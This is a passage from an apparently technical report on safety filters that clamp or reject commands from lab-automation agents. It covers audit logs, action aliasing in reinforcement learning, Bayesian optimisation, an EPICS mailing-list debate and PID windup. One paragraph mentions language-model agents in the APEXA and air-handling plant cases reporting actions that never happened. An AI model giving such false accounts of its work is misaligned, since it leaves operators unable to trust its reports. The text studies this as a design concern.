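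Silent rejection can produce an even more misleading log, because the result depends on the order of the requests. Suppose the reactor's controller behaves like SMC's, acknowledging values above 80 °C but discarding them, and the agent requests 80, 100, 60 and then 120 °C. The reactor runs at 80, 80, 60 and 60 °C. Sorted by the requested temperatures in the log, the yields are 77.5, 89.5, 89.5 and 77.5%, which form a neat peak centred on 90 °C. This peak looks like the result of a successful experiment, whereas a plateau that starts exactly at the ceiling might make a chemist suspicious.

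### What a sound record holds

The remedy is to store the requested, applied and measured values in separate fields, along with the rule that acted and the time. An entry for the last run in the plateau example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested value | 120 °C, from the agent |
| Applied value | 80 °C, read back from the controller |
| Measured value | 79.6 °C on average during the reaction |
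| Rule that acted | Upper temperature limit of 80 °C, limits file version 7; clamped |
| Time | Request at 14:02:10, setpoint changed at 14:02:11, reaction from 14:45 to 15:15 |

The applied value should come from the instrument, because a command may change after it leaves the filter. If the filter lowers 95 °C to 80 °C and the driver then lowers it to 70 °C, the filter's log will contain 80 °C. In-range values can change too. SMC's controller rounds to steps of 0.1 °C, so a request for 25.04 °C becomes 25.0 °C.

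The applied value can also change without a command. SMC's controllers have two commands for setting the temperature, and a setpoint sent with one of them is lost when the power goes off. A program that reads the setpoint at regular intervals would detect this, but one that logs it only after each command would not.

The entry for the rule needs a version or a copy of the limit, since limits change. In JackLin's system the range also depended on who was logged in, so someone reading "clamped to the maximum" a month later couldn't tell what the maximum had been. The times have to be separate because the reactor warms slowly, and a measurement from the first minute gives no information about the reaction.

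### How existing systems compare

Zhu and colleagues designed the Lab Agent Protocol's results to be reproducible. Each result includes a provenance block with the exact parameters and their hash, the start and end times, the firmware version, conditions such as room temperature, and any approval token. A separate part of the result contains the measurements, with their units, uncertainty and calibration.

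The block has only one parameter field, so it doesn't separate requested from applied values. It doesn't need to under the protocol's refusal rule, because any completed task should have run as requested. But if the underlying device silently clamps or rounds values, as Beckhoff's and SMC's equipment does, the result would contain the requested value instead of the applied one. The digital signature would guarantee only that nobody had altered the result since it was signed.

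The protocol handles changes to a request better when the agent describes a measurement in ordinary language, such as a "fine-step" X-ray scan from 10 to 80 degrees. The instrument's software proposes exact settings and lists any it had to fill in, such as a step of 0.01°, as assumptions. The agent must confirm this proposal before the scan starts, and the result can link back to the proposal. A filter could propose a clamped value in the same way, and the record would then show that the agent had accepted it.

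Software for beamlines, the experimental stations at large X-ray sources, already separates two of the three values. Zhu and colleagues report that Bluesky, an experiment-control system, runs on 26 of the 28 beamlines at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York. BCDA-APS's *Coming to Bluesky from EPICS* lists separate attributes for a device's setpoint and its position, which is the software's best estimate of where the device is now.

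When an agent asks for a relative change, the result depends on whether the software starts from the hardware's setpoint or from the last request. The ISIS Computing Group, which develops control software for a neutron source in England, provides a Bluesky device that reads the setpoint back from the hardware where possible, and recommends it for relative moves. Suppose a filter has clamped a request for 95 °C to 80 °C and the agent then asks for 10 °C less. If the software starts from the hardware's setpoint, it sends 70 °C. If it starts from the last request, it sends 85 °C, the filter clamps that to 80 °C, and the reactor doesn't cool.

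Once the setpoint field holds 80 °C from the hardware, neither field contains the original 95 °C, so the laboratory has to log the request separately.

In the European Union, the formal rules for medicine manufacturers' electronic records are in Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice. According to *EU GMP Annex 11 Requirements for Computerised Systems in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, a summary by the company TechnoLynx, an audit trail must capture the old value, the new value, the person or system that made the change, and the time.

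An audit trail that stores only a setpoint's old and new values can omit the value the agent requested. If a reactor is set to 25 °C and a filter clamps a request for 95 °C to 80 °C, the trail shows 25 as the old value and 80 as the new one, but not the 95. A laboratory could fix this by treating the agent's request as a separate record, so that the clamp is logged as a change from 95 to 80 made by the filter. A refusal would need its own entry because it changes no value.

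Regulators are revising Annex 11. *Annex 11 Draft* (2025) reports that a draft came out in July 2025 and the consultation ran until October. The European Commission says the draft strengthens controls on data integrity and audit trails. GMP Publishing reports that the drafting group then had about 2,900 comments to review. The regulators' work plan scheduled the amendment for the last quarter of 2026. Annex 11 doesn't apply to a university laboratory studying a new reaction, but recording who or what changed a number would be useful there too.

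### What is lost if the log holds only applied values

Logging only the applied values would be enough to prevent the false plateau, because the log would contain one run at 60 °C and three at 80 °C, each with the correct yield. If a laboratory can keep only one number besides the measurement, it should be the applied value.

But such a log hides mistakes in the requests. Suppose an agent sends Fahrenheit values to a Celsius controller. The plan calls for 80, 60 and 25 °C, so the agent sends 176, 140 and 77. The filter clamps the first two to 80 °C and passes the third, because 77 is in range. The log then contains 80, 80 and 77 °C, which looks like an ordinary set of warm runs, and the first value happens to be correct. If the log also showed the requested values, anyone who knew the plan would recognise the error at once.

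Unplanned repeats also look deliberate in the log. A reader who sees three runs at 80 °C may conclude that the agent was checking how well the result repeated. If the agent also chose a dosing rate to suit 120 °C, the log will show an odd dosing rate at 80 °C with no explanation.

Requests beyond a limit also provide useful information about the limit. In the yield example, the best temperature is 85 °C, which is 5 °C above the ceiling. Repeated requests for temperatures between 82 and 88 °C are a reason to ask an engineer whether the vessel can safely go a little higher, but nobody would see those requests in a record that kept only the clamped value of 80 °C.

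### Refused commands

Many programs log an experiment only when it produces a result, so they don't record refused commands. Under the Lab Agent Protocol, a refused task ends as "rejected" and produces no result, so a laboratory that keeps only results has no record of the refusal.

The missing entry matters most when the refusal affected the sample, as with the reactor that stayed at 75 °C after a refused request for −10 °C. Someone reading the temperature record later might see two extra hours at 75 °C but could not tell that the agent had tried to stop the reaction.

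Logged refusals also explain gaps in the data. If a dataset contains nothing above 80 °C because the agent requested higher temperatures and was refused, the log would show this. Without it, a reader may assume that the agent had tried higher temperatures and found the results poor, or had good reason to ignore them. Joo and Kim could sort the refusals at their air-handling plant by cause only because the safety layer had logged them.

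The entry for a refused command should contain the requested value, the rule that blocked it, the time and the setpoint that stayed in force. The yield field should stay empty. If the refused command was for 95 °C, a zero would falsely indicate that the reaction was run at that temperature and gave no product.

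## What an agent learns when its commands are changed

An agent uses each log entry straight away to choose its next command, so a misleading entry can affect that choice even if a chemist corrects the log months later. How much a changed command misleads the agent depends on how the agent learns.

The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the current state of the equipment. Many of these programs also train a critic, which estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and then adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

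### Action aliasing

Suppose, for illustration, that the yield of a reaction, in per cent, is 90 − 0.02(*T* − 60)², so it peaks at 60 °C. The reactor has its usual ceiling of 80 °C, the filter clamps requests above it to 80 °C, and the reward is the yield. An agent that requests 75 °C gets a yield of 85.5%. If it tries 74 °C, it gets 86.1%, so it learns to go lower and eventually finds the peak.

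An agent that starts at 95 °C gets 82%, which is the yield at 80 °C. It also gets 82% if it tries 94 or 96 °C. Small changes to the request don't change the reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a lower temperature and may never reach 60 °C.

When the filter turns many different requests into the same applied action, they all lead to the same result and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Projection onto a convex set moves requests to the same point on the limit if they lie straight out from it at that point. In the flow reactor with the joint limit *T* + 20*c* ≤ 160, projection in °C and mol/L turns requests for 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 mol/L at 140 °C into almost the same command, about 140 °C and 1.00 mol/L.

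When one setting is clamped at its limit, the agent can still learn by varying the other. A request for 120 °C and 2.5 mol/L becomes about 120 °C and 2.00 mol/L, which is a different experiment with a different reward. The agent loses more information when both settings are clamped. In the two-pump reactor, any request with both flows above 5 mL/min is changed to 5 mL/min for each pump.

Rejecting the commands would not by itself restore the lost information. Requests for 81 and 120 °C would both leave the setpoint at 25 °C, and an algorithm that reads only rewards cannot use the error message.

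### A filter in the environment or in the policy

A programmer can treat the filter as part of the environment, like the reactor itself. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the critic learns the value of each request. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfect critic would then give every aliased request the same value. Its estimates would be flat above 80 °C, so the policy would have no gradient to follow there.

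Alternatively, the programmer can make the filter the last step of the policy. The critic then rates only applied actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the request would affect the reward:

change in reward per degree requested = (change in reward per degree applied) × (change in applied temperature per degree requested).

At a request of 95 °C, the first factor is −0.8 percentage points per degree, because a cooler reactor would give a better yield. But the second factor is zero, because a slightly lower request would still produce 80 °C. The product is zero, so the policy does not change.

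In theory, the best achievable result is the same whether the filter is in the policy or the environment. The training steps are also identical for some algorithms, which choose actions at random from a learned distribution and use critics that rate states instead of actions. The placement matters for algorithms whose policy always chooses the same action in the same state. For these, the zero in the formula is exact when the filter is in the policy. If the filter is in the environment, the flatness depends on the critic's accuracy, and an imperfect critic may keep enough slope to lead the agent back into the permitted range.

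Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with TD3, a widely used algorithm of the second type. The table shows the average total reward; values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Balancing a drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
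| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never settled on a good policy. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other arrangement, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The two columns with remedies somewhat overstate performance, because they show the best of several settings and results varied widely between runs.

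### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command. A common choice is

penalty = *w*(*u* − *v*)²,

where *u* is the requested value, *v* is the applied value and *w* is a weight that the programmer chooses.

In the yield example, with *w* = 0.02, a request for 95 °C loses 0.02 × 15² = 4.5 points and a request for 94 °C loses 3.9. The lower request now earns more, although the reactor runs at 80 °C both times. The agent therefore learns to lower its requests to 80 °C, and then to 60 °C because the yield rises as the reactor temperature falls toward that point.

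The training program can calculate the penalty only if it has both the requested and the applied value. If the filter clamps silently, the program has to read the setpoint back after every command.

On the drone task, a penalty with *w* = 2 cut the average number of corrections per test run from 194 to 46. On the pendulum task, the same weight lowered the average reward from −11.5 to −45.5. The filter had hardly ever corrected the trained pendulum agent even without a penalty, so the penalty had little to improve.

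The penalty with *w* = 2 also lowered the average reward on the obstacle task, from −34.2 to −48.1, because the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles. A laboratory could have a similar problem when the best permitted temperature is the ceiling itself. An agent that explores by varying its requests around 80 °C is penalized for those above the ceiling but not for those below it, so it may settle a few degrees too low.

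### When learning stops altogether

Markgraf and colleagues concluded that action aliasing does less harm when the filter is in the environment. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) found that aliasing can still stop an agent from learning anything. Their filter projects each action using a Koopman model, which approximates a complicated system with linear equations in a larger set of variables. One of their test systems was CartPole, a simulated cart that must move back and forth to keep a pole upright.

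Four of the ten CartPole runs never learned the task. Their final scores were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the other six. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55% of the agent's action range to a single action. The critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. The critic had learned to value all actions almost equally, so its estimates could not guide the policy toward better ones.

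Kushwaha and Biron then added a penalty on the squared correction, measured as a fraction of half the action range. With a weight of 0.3, all four failed runs recovered, scoring between 134 and 137, and the successful runs were unaffected. With a weight of 1, one run recovered only partly.

A laboratory could create the same conditions by accident. If an agent can request anything from 0 to 200 °C and the filter clamps at 80 °C, every request in the top 60% of the range produces 80 °C. An agent that starts with random requests would run most of its early experiments at that temperature, and the critic might learn that temperature doesn't matter.

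Agents trained with the penalty may still need the filter, even if they rarely trigger it. When Kushwaha and Biron switched the filter off after training, the drone agents stayed within the protected limits in nearly every test, but the CartPole agents broke a limit in 15% of tests on one task and 30% on the other.

These results all come from simulations, where an agent can make hundreds of thousands of attempts. They are good evidence that action aliasing can stop this kind of learning, but they don't show how often it would happen in a laboratory.

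### Replacing and masking actions

An earlier comparison suggests that projection may not be the best filter for learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on filters with hard safety guarantees and sorts the methods into projection, replacement and masking. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be unrelated to the request. Masking restricts the agent's choices so that it cannot request an unsafe action.

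They tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. Every method kept the system safe. On the drone, the harder of the two tasks, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave the best average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection.

Random replacement probably did well because it spread the agent's attempts over the whole safe range, whereas projection concentrated them at the edge. That spread is useful in a simulation, where attempts use few resources. In a laboratory, random replacement could run an experiment at 37 °C when the agent had requested 95 °C, using up reagents on conditions that nobody chose.

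Masking suits a laboratory better, at least for simple ranges. The agent can output a number *p* between 0 and 1, which the software converts to a temperature:

*T* = 5 + 75*p*.

An output of 0 gives 5 °C, 0.5 gives 42.5 °C and 1 gives 80 °C. Each output produces a different temperature, so there is no action aliasing and the filter has nothing to correct. Krasowski and colleagues used a similar formula, which worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone. The formula requires the permitted settings to form a box, so it can't exactly represent a joint limit on several settings.

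### Bayesian optimisation with the wrong temperatures

Laboratories more often use Bayesian optimisation, which needs far fewer experiments. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any setting, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is small near settings the laboratory has already tried. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two into a score, and the algorithm requests the setting with the highest score. A setting can score well because the model predicts a good result or because the result is still very uncertain.

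The method relies on a table that pairs each result with the right setting. *Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) describes what happens when the setting changes on the way to the experiment. The algorithm selects *x*, a disturbance turns it into *x*′, and the measurement is

*y* = *f*(*x*′) + noise.

The measurement is therefore a result for *x*′. If the table lists it under *x*, the algorithm fits its model to the wrong function.

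With silent clamping, the algorithm learns the wrong function, one with a false plateau above the ceiling. Suppose it can search from 60 to 120 °C and the filter clamps at 80 °C. Two thirds of the search range then produces the same experiment. The algorithm treats 90, 100 and 110 °C as three new settings, and each run lowers its estimated uncertainty about a temperature the reactor never reached. It may use many of its allotted runs this way before it tries 70 °C.

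*Bayesian optimisation under uncertain inputs* (2019) deals with settings that change at random, such as when a robot travels to a chosen place to take a measurement but ends up somewhere nearby and can only estimate where. The paper's method gives the model a probability distribution over places instead of a single point. A laboratory with a clamping filter has an easier problem, because the program can usually read back the exact setpoint. But ignoring clamping may do more harm than ignoring random errors. Random errors go in both directions and mostly blur the model, while clamping at a ceiling always lowers the temperature, so more experiments only make the plateau look more certain.

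### How correct labels can leave the search stuck

Recording the applied temperature corrects the model of the chemistry, but it can leave the algorithm stuck in a loop if it can still request temperatures above the ceiling. The table never gains a result for 110 °C, so the model's uncertainty there stays high and 110 °C may keep the highest score. Each time the algorithm requests 110 °C, the filter clamps it to 80 °C and the table gains another result for 80 °C.

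The same loop can occur when a setting must be a whole number. A common shortcut is to let the algorithm choose any number and then round it. As *Dealing with Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2017) explains, the rounded setting may be one the algorithm has already tried. The new result then may not change the acquisition function, so the algorithm can repeat the same experiment forever.

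The programmer can avoid the loop by giving the model the unrounded number, which is equivalent to logging the requested temperature. However, *Dealing with Categorical and Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) points out that the model then does not account for ranges of requests that all produce the same experiment.

A better solution is to build the rounding into the model. A Gaussian process uses a function called a kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′), to measure how similar two settings are. If *T* is the rounding rule, the modified kernel is

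*K*(*T*(*x*), *T*(*x*′)),

so the model treats two requests as identical whenever they lead to the same experiment. The same idea should work for clamping. If *T* clamps at 80 °C, a single run at 80 °C reduces the model's uncertainty about 90, 100 and 110 °C as well, and the algorithm has no reason to keep requesting them. For a fixed range, it is simpler still to limit the search to temperatures up to 80 °C.

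Some equipment accepts only a few settings with unequal gaps, such as 60, 80 and 120 °C. Zhang, John and colleagues (2026) adapted a method for this case in *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences*. When a suggestion falls between 60 and 80 °C, the method gives each of those two settings a probability and averages their scores, so it never scores a temperature that the equipment cannot run.

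### The cost of repeated experiments

*Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameters Tuning in Neural Networks* (Onorato and Liuzzi, 2024) measured the effect of rounding in about 31,000 runs on mathematical test functions and on choosing settings for training neural networks, such as the number of units in a layer. When the algorithm rounded its suggestions to a coarse grid, up to 49% of its trials repeated earlier ones, and one run suggested the same settings 34 times.

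The final results were barely worse, but the search took about four more trials to find a good setting. If each experiment takes two hours, that would add a full working day.

Rounding caused only a small part of the repetition, at most about 7 percentage points. Most repeats happened because the algorithm did not exclude settings it had already tried. On some tasks it also kept returning to the same point at the edge of the permitted range, and rounding did not cause this. A temperature search limited to 80 °C may therefore still repeat runs at exactly 80 °C. A few repeats help to measure experimental scatter, but a chemist should decide how many are worth paying for.

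One method in the study gave the model the unrounded suggestion, so every input was slightly wrong. Overall, it did no worse than the version that used the rounded value. This suggests that the log can safely contain requested values when a controller rounds to 0.1 °C. It doesn't show that this is safe when a controller clamps, because rounding changes a setting by at most half a step, whereas clamping 120 °C to 80 °C changes it by 40 °C.

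### Which value to learn from

The evidence on Bayesian optimisation favours learning from the applied value. But the critic in Kushwaha and Biron's method learned from requested values. When they trained it on applied actions instead, the results were the same on seven of eight tasks and worse on the eighth, a CartPole task. There, one of five runs failed to learn even with the penalty, and the trained agent broke a safety limit in 92% of its tests.

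These findings don't conflict, because the two learners make different predictions. In the reaction whose yield peaks at 60 °C, an agent requests 120 °C, the filter clamps the request to 80 °C, and the yield is 82%. A prediction of 82% is correct for a request of 120 °C as long as the filter stays in place, but wrong for a reaction actually run at 120 °C, which would yield 18%.

A model of the chemistry predicts what happens at a given temperature, so it needs the applied value or, better, the measured one. The critic for an agent that acts through a filter needs the requested value, because it predicts what happens after a request. If the critic learns only from applied values, it has no data above 80 °C, so its ratings of requests for 120 °C are guesses.

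A critic can learn from applied actions if the filter is part of the policy, because the algorithm then uses the critic to rate only applied actions. In general, a learner should train on the same kind of action that it will later rate.

Krasowski and colleagues found more mixed results. Training on the applied action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. They suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the applied action is less likely to be one the agent would have chosen. This matters for algorithms that assume their training data came from their current policy. Training on the requested action with a penalty worked best for both kinds of filter, and they recommend it where possible.

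A critic trained on requests learns estimates that depend on the filter's limits. If the laboratory raises the temperature ceiling from 80 to 100 °C, a request for 95 °C runs at 95 °C instead of 80 °C, and the critic's estimate for that request is out of date. A model of the chemistry is still valid, because the new ceiling doesn't change how the reaction behaves at a given temperature. With a rate limit, the result of a request also depends on the previous setpoint, so the critic needs that as an input too. If the log records requested and executed values in separate fields, the laboratory can train either kind of learner from the same experiments.

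### Language models and the word "success"

A language model that runs an experiment usually learns by reading the replies to its commands, without training a critic or changing its own parameters. The results from simulated carts and drones therefore don't predict how it will respond to a clamped command. It may understand a limit from one clear message, where a reinforcement learning program would need thousands of attempts, but a single misleading message may also give it a false belief.

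Suppose an agent requests 120 °C, the filter silently clamps the value to 80 °C, and the reply is "success". Before the reply, the agent might reasonably have assigned a 95% chance to everything working as described, 3% to silent clamping and 2% to a weak heater (illustrative numbers). The reply would be the same in all three cases, so it should not change these estimates.

If the thermometer then settles at 79.6 °C, that rules out the first explanation. The chance of clamping rises to 60% and the chance of a weak heater to 40%. Reading back the setpoint distinguishes the two, because 80 °C would point to clamping and 120 °C to a weak heater. A capable model could work this out, but only if it has access to both readings and checks them.

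An agent that receives only the yields is worse off because it sees only the false plateau. It could reasonably conclude that the reaction tolerates heat well, and might suggest a chemical explanation. If it saves that conclusion in its notes, later agents will start from it.

In the APEXA and air-handling plant cases, models reported actions that had never happened, which suggests that a model may assume a command has worked without checking. Neither case involved a clamped command, so they don't show how often an agent would overlook one.

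The remedy is simpler for a language model than for a reinforcement learning program, because the filter can report what it did in words. A reply such as "requested 120 °C, applied 80 °C, upper limit 80 °C" gives the agent the correct temperature to record with its results and the limit for its next request. The agents at the air-handling plant learned largely from refusals which setpoint they could change, so agents could probably use a message like this too.

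The explanation also has to reach the agent that interprets the results, which may not be the agent that sent the command, as in QuEra's first laser task. If an agent sends its commands through a script, the script has to save the notice with the data.

Action aliasing could return if a laboratory used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself on the yields. Requests for 81 and 120 °C would earn the same reward whatever message the model received, so the training program might still need to penalize the correction.

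A laboratory can test its agent before a campaign by connecting it to a simulated reactor that clamps temperatures without telling it. The agent requests several temperatures above the reactor's limit and then writes up its results. If it reports that the reaction ran at the requested temperatures, it should not use equipment that clamps silently.

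## When clamping is the better response

The Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), some of the most widely used control software in science, runs many particle accelerators and X-ray beamlines. It has clamped values for decades, although silent clamping can mislead an agent. EPICS represents each input or output of a machine as a software object called a record. The analog output record, which sends numbers to devices, has a low and a high "drive limit" and changes any value outside them to the nearer limit.

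### The 2002 dispute among EPICS users

In April 2002, EPICS users argued about whether clamping was right. In *AO Record*, a message to the EPICS mailing list from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Kasemir (2002) gave the example of an output with limits of 0 and 10 and a current value of 0.5. If an operator means to enter 0.6 but types 60, clamping sends the output to 10. Kasemir thought it might be better to stay at 0.5 and let the operator try again, and proposed a new field that would set each record to "clamp" or "reject". Clamping would remain the default, so existing systems would not change.

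The example is strong because clamping turns a typing error into the largest increase the limits allow, even though an entry of 60 gives no reason to think the operator wanted 10.

Mooney (2002), at the Advanced Photon Source, would have made rejection the default but saw a problem with it. A screen that shows one decimal place displays a limit of 9.996 as 10.0, so the record would ignore an operator's entry of 10.0 for no visible reason. Mooney expected that users who weren't told why would reboot the equipment and complain that EPICS had crashed. Redman (2002) also preferred rejection in most cases, but pointed out that neither the old nor the new code recorded the attempt, so a bad value from a screen or another program would "vanish mysteriously, leaving no trace".

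Franksen (2002), at the BESSY synchrotron in Berlin, objected that rejection can make the output jump at the edge of the range. If the limits are 0 and 100 and the current value is 5, entering 100 sets the output to 100, but entering 101 leaves it at 5. Clamping avoids this jump by setting the output to 100 in both cases. Franksen argued that a record that rejects a value must also go into an alarm state so that the user can see something is wrong, and that clamping should trigger a notice too.

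Dalesio (2002) replied that the right response depends on why the value is out of range. If a feedback controller calculates an output beyond what the hardware can deliver, the engineer may want it clamped to the limit. If the calculation used a bad sensor reading, the engineer may want the equipment to go to a safe state instead.

Rivers (2002), a beamline scientist, wrote that the EPICS motor record rejected moves beyond its limits and set a warning flag. Rivers considered this usually right because such a request was probably an operator's error. But a week earlier, Rivers had changed the program for a monochromator, a device that selects one X-ray wavelength, to clamp instead. When the program calculated a motor position beyond the limit, it now moved the motor to the limit.

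These cases differ in where the number came from. A typed number beyond the limit is probably a mistake, so the limit is no more likely than any other value to be what the operator wanted. A number from a working formula probably calls for a change in the right direction, and the limit is as far in that direction as the equipment can go. An agent's request for 95 °C could be a slip or a deliberate choice, so it is more like the typed number.

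### What became of the proposal

Kasemir withdrew the new field after Franksen's objection and asked whether anyone had time to work on the alternatives. Meanwhile, anyone who needed rejection could add a modified copy of the record to their own system. EPICS's current manual, *Analog Output Record (ao)*, still describes clipping, and Lange (2024) reminded users of it on the same mailing list. But the continued use of clipping is weak evidence that clamping is the better default. Several users preferred rejection, nobody refuted the example of 0.6 and 60, and the change seems to have lapsed partly because nobody had time for it.

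Users who want rejection can come close to it with the record's existing fields. Johnson (2002) suggested setting the alarm limits where the drive limits would be, marking values beyond them as invalid, and configuring the record not to send invalid values. The hardware then never receives an out-of-range number, but the record stays in alarm. A reply signed Andrew (2015) recommended the same settings to a user who had asked how to ignore out-of-range values, and called them about the only option within the record itself.

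In this EPICS record, the clipped value overwrites the request, so after a request for 60 the record contains 10 and only the agent's own log contains the 60. The record also sends a notification when its value changes. Kasemir explained that if the output is already at 10, a request for 60 leaves it there and triggers no notification, so a program waiting for one would wait forever.

Someone who wants to lock a setting at 50 might set both drive limits to 50. But the code enforces the limits only if the high one is greater than the low one, so the record then accepts any value. Johnson (2014) defended this behavior as a necessary way to disable clipping, and corrected the documentation, which had implied the opposite.

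### Why feedback controllers need clamping

Clamping is most clearly the better response in Dalesio's first case, the feedback controller. Most such controllers use a method called PID. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of those that hold a process at a setpoint used PID. A PID controller calculates its output from the error, the difference between the setpoint and the measured value. Two of the output's three parts matter here. One is proportional to the present error, and the other, the integral term, accumulates past errors.

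Suppose a reactor is at 25 °C with its heater at 5% power, and the agent makes a valid request for 80 °C (the numbers here and below are illustrative). If the controller adds 2% power for each degree of error, its first output is 5 + 2 × 55 = 115%. A filter that clamped this output would send 100%, and the reactor would warm up. A filter that rejected it would leave the heater at 5% and the reactor at 25 °C. The controller's integral term would then grow, making every later output higher still, so the filter would reject those too. The reactor would never warm up, even though both the setpoint and full heater power were permitted.

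The controller sends a new value about every second and keeps driving the reactor toward the same setpoint, so clamping its output only makes the reactor take longer to get there, as with the barrier functions described earlier. Clamping the setpoint itself would change the value the reactor settles at.

### Why the controller must know the applied value

Clamping the output is only half of the solution. Suppose a simpler controller has only an integral term and adds 1% heater power per minute for each degree of error. The heater is already at full power, but cold reagent keeps the mixture 20 °C below the setpoint for 10 minutes. The integral term grows by

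1 × 20 × 10 = 200%,

so the controller now demands 300% while the heater delivers 100%. Engineers call this windup.

When the mixture reaches the setpoint, the heater stays at full power because the demand is still far above 100%. The excess falls only while the mixture is too hot. Removing 200% takes 40 minutes if the mixture is 5 °C too hot, or 10 minutes if it is 20 °C too hot. The controller therefore overshoots badly, even though every value the heater received was within its limits.

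The fault is easy to miss because the output looks normal. Control Guru, a website on process control, warns that clipping the output does not stop the integral term from growing. In its example, the output seems stuck at 0% while the algorithm is calculating negative valve positions.

The remedy is to give the controller the applied value. In a method called back-calculation, as IEEE, the engineering society, describes it, the difference between the demanded and the applied output feeds back into the integral term. For the simple controller, with *u* as the demand, *v* as the applied power and *e* as the error, the rule becomes

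d*u*/d*t* = *e* + (*v* − *u*)/*τ*,

where *τ* is a time that the engineer chooses. If *τ* is 1 minute and the error is 20 °C, the demand stops growing when *u* − *v* reaches 20%. It therefore levels off at 120% instead of climbing to 300%. As the error shrinks, so does the excess, and little is left when the mixture reaches the setpoint.

Other anti-windup methods limit the integral term directly. For example, the feedback record described in EPICS's *EPID Record* limits both its output and its integral term. According to the University of Illinois' *Lecture 10B*, anti-windup prevents the overshoot and oscillation, but the response is still slower because of the equipment's physical limits.

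A separate safety filter can defeat a controller's own protection against integral windup. Suppose the controller is built for outputs of 0 to 100%, and a laboratory adds a filter that caps the heater at 60%. When the controller's output is 90%, the protection doesn't activate because the output is still within the controller's range. The integral term keeps growing until the output reaches 100%, which is 40 percentage points above the cap, and the controller has to work off that excess later. To prevent this, either the filter has to send the applied 60% back to the controller, or the engineer has to enter the same cap in both places.

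An agent working as a feedback controller can wind up in the same way. For example, a script might read a solution's pH every minute and add 1 mL/min to its last requested pump rate until the pH is right. If the pump clamps the rate at 5 mL/min without reporting it, the requested rate may reach 15 mL/min by the time the pH is right. The script then has to step down ten times before the pump starts to slow, so the pH overshoots. A script that calculates each step from the pump's actual rate avoids this.

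### Requests that are barely over the limit

Mooney's example of 10.0 and 9.996 supports clamping even when a person or an agent chose the number. The difference of 0.004 is too small to appear on the screen and, in most experiments, to matter. SMC's temperature controllers round to steps of 0.1 °C, so with a ceiling of 80.0 °C, a request for 80.04 °C would become 80.0 °C anyway. Rejecting it would make the agent send another command without protecting anything.

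Rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic can push a command slightly over a limit. Most programming languages calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a script that adds doses of 0.1 and 0.2 mL can exceed a strict limit of 0.3 mL.

A sensible rule is to clamp a request if it exceeds the limit by less than half of the instrument's smallest step, and to reject it otherwise. With a limit of 80.0 °C and steps of 0.1 °C, the filter would clamp 80.04 °C and reject 80.06 °C. This doesn't loosen the limit, because the applied value is still 80.0 °C. The filter should still report the change so that the agent can see the exact limit.

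Clamping can also be reasonable for larger differences if the setting is harmless and the analysis can allow for the change. The documentation of areaDetector, EPICS software for cameras and other detectors, describes a driver that sets out-of-range parameters to the minimum or maximum and reports the value in effect in a separate readback field. If an agent asks for a 12-second exposure and the camera's maximum is 10 seconds, the image will be slightly darker. An agent that has read the readback field can divide the brightness by 10 instead of 12, or take another image.

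### Requests that are in range but too fast

When a command breaks only a rate limit, the agent's target is permitted and only the speed is wrong. The glass reactor's limit is 2 °C a minute, so a filter that rejected larger steps would force the agent to send 18 commands, one a minute, to get from 25 to 60 °C. It is simpler to clamp each step and keep the target.

The EPICS output record handles rate limits better than drive limits. It keeps the target value and the value it is currently sending in separate fields, and a flag shows when the two differ, so a program reading the record can tell that the output is still moving toward its target. However, the rate setting limits the change each time the record runs, regardless of the time between runs. A limit of 2 °C is right for the glass reactor if the record runs once a minute, but it allows 12 °C a minute if somebody changes the schedule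 to once every 10 seconds.

Ramps also complicate rejection, because the filter can fall back on either the current setpoint or the ramp's target. Suppose the reactor's setpoint is ramping from 25 to 60 °C and has reached 41 °C when the agent sends an invalid request for 95 °C. The filter could hold the setpoint at 41 °C or let it continue to 60 °C. Luedeke (2002), at the Swiss Light Source, noticed that Kasemir's code would have stopped the ramp, leaving the output at a value no user had set. Luedeke preferred to let the ramp continue. That seems right for an agent too, since it will expect a refused command to leave the previous one unaffected.

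A slow ramp doesn't make clamping safe for a mistyped number. In Kasemir's first example, a rate limit would turn the jump from 0.5 to 10 into a gradual climb. That would give the operator time to notice the mistake, but Kasemir thought seeing the value start moving towards the limit would be confusing.

### Emergency commands

Refusing a command does the most harm when the agent is trying to make the equipment safer. Suppose a reaction gives off 800 W, the cooling removes 100 W for each L/min of coolant flow, and the mixture needs 2 kJ to warm by 1 °C (again, illustrative numbers). The coolant is flowing at 2 L/min, so the net heating is 600 W and the mixture warms by 18 °C a minute. The agent requests 12 L/min, but the pump's limit is 10 L/min.

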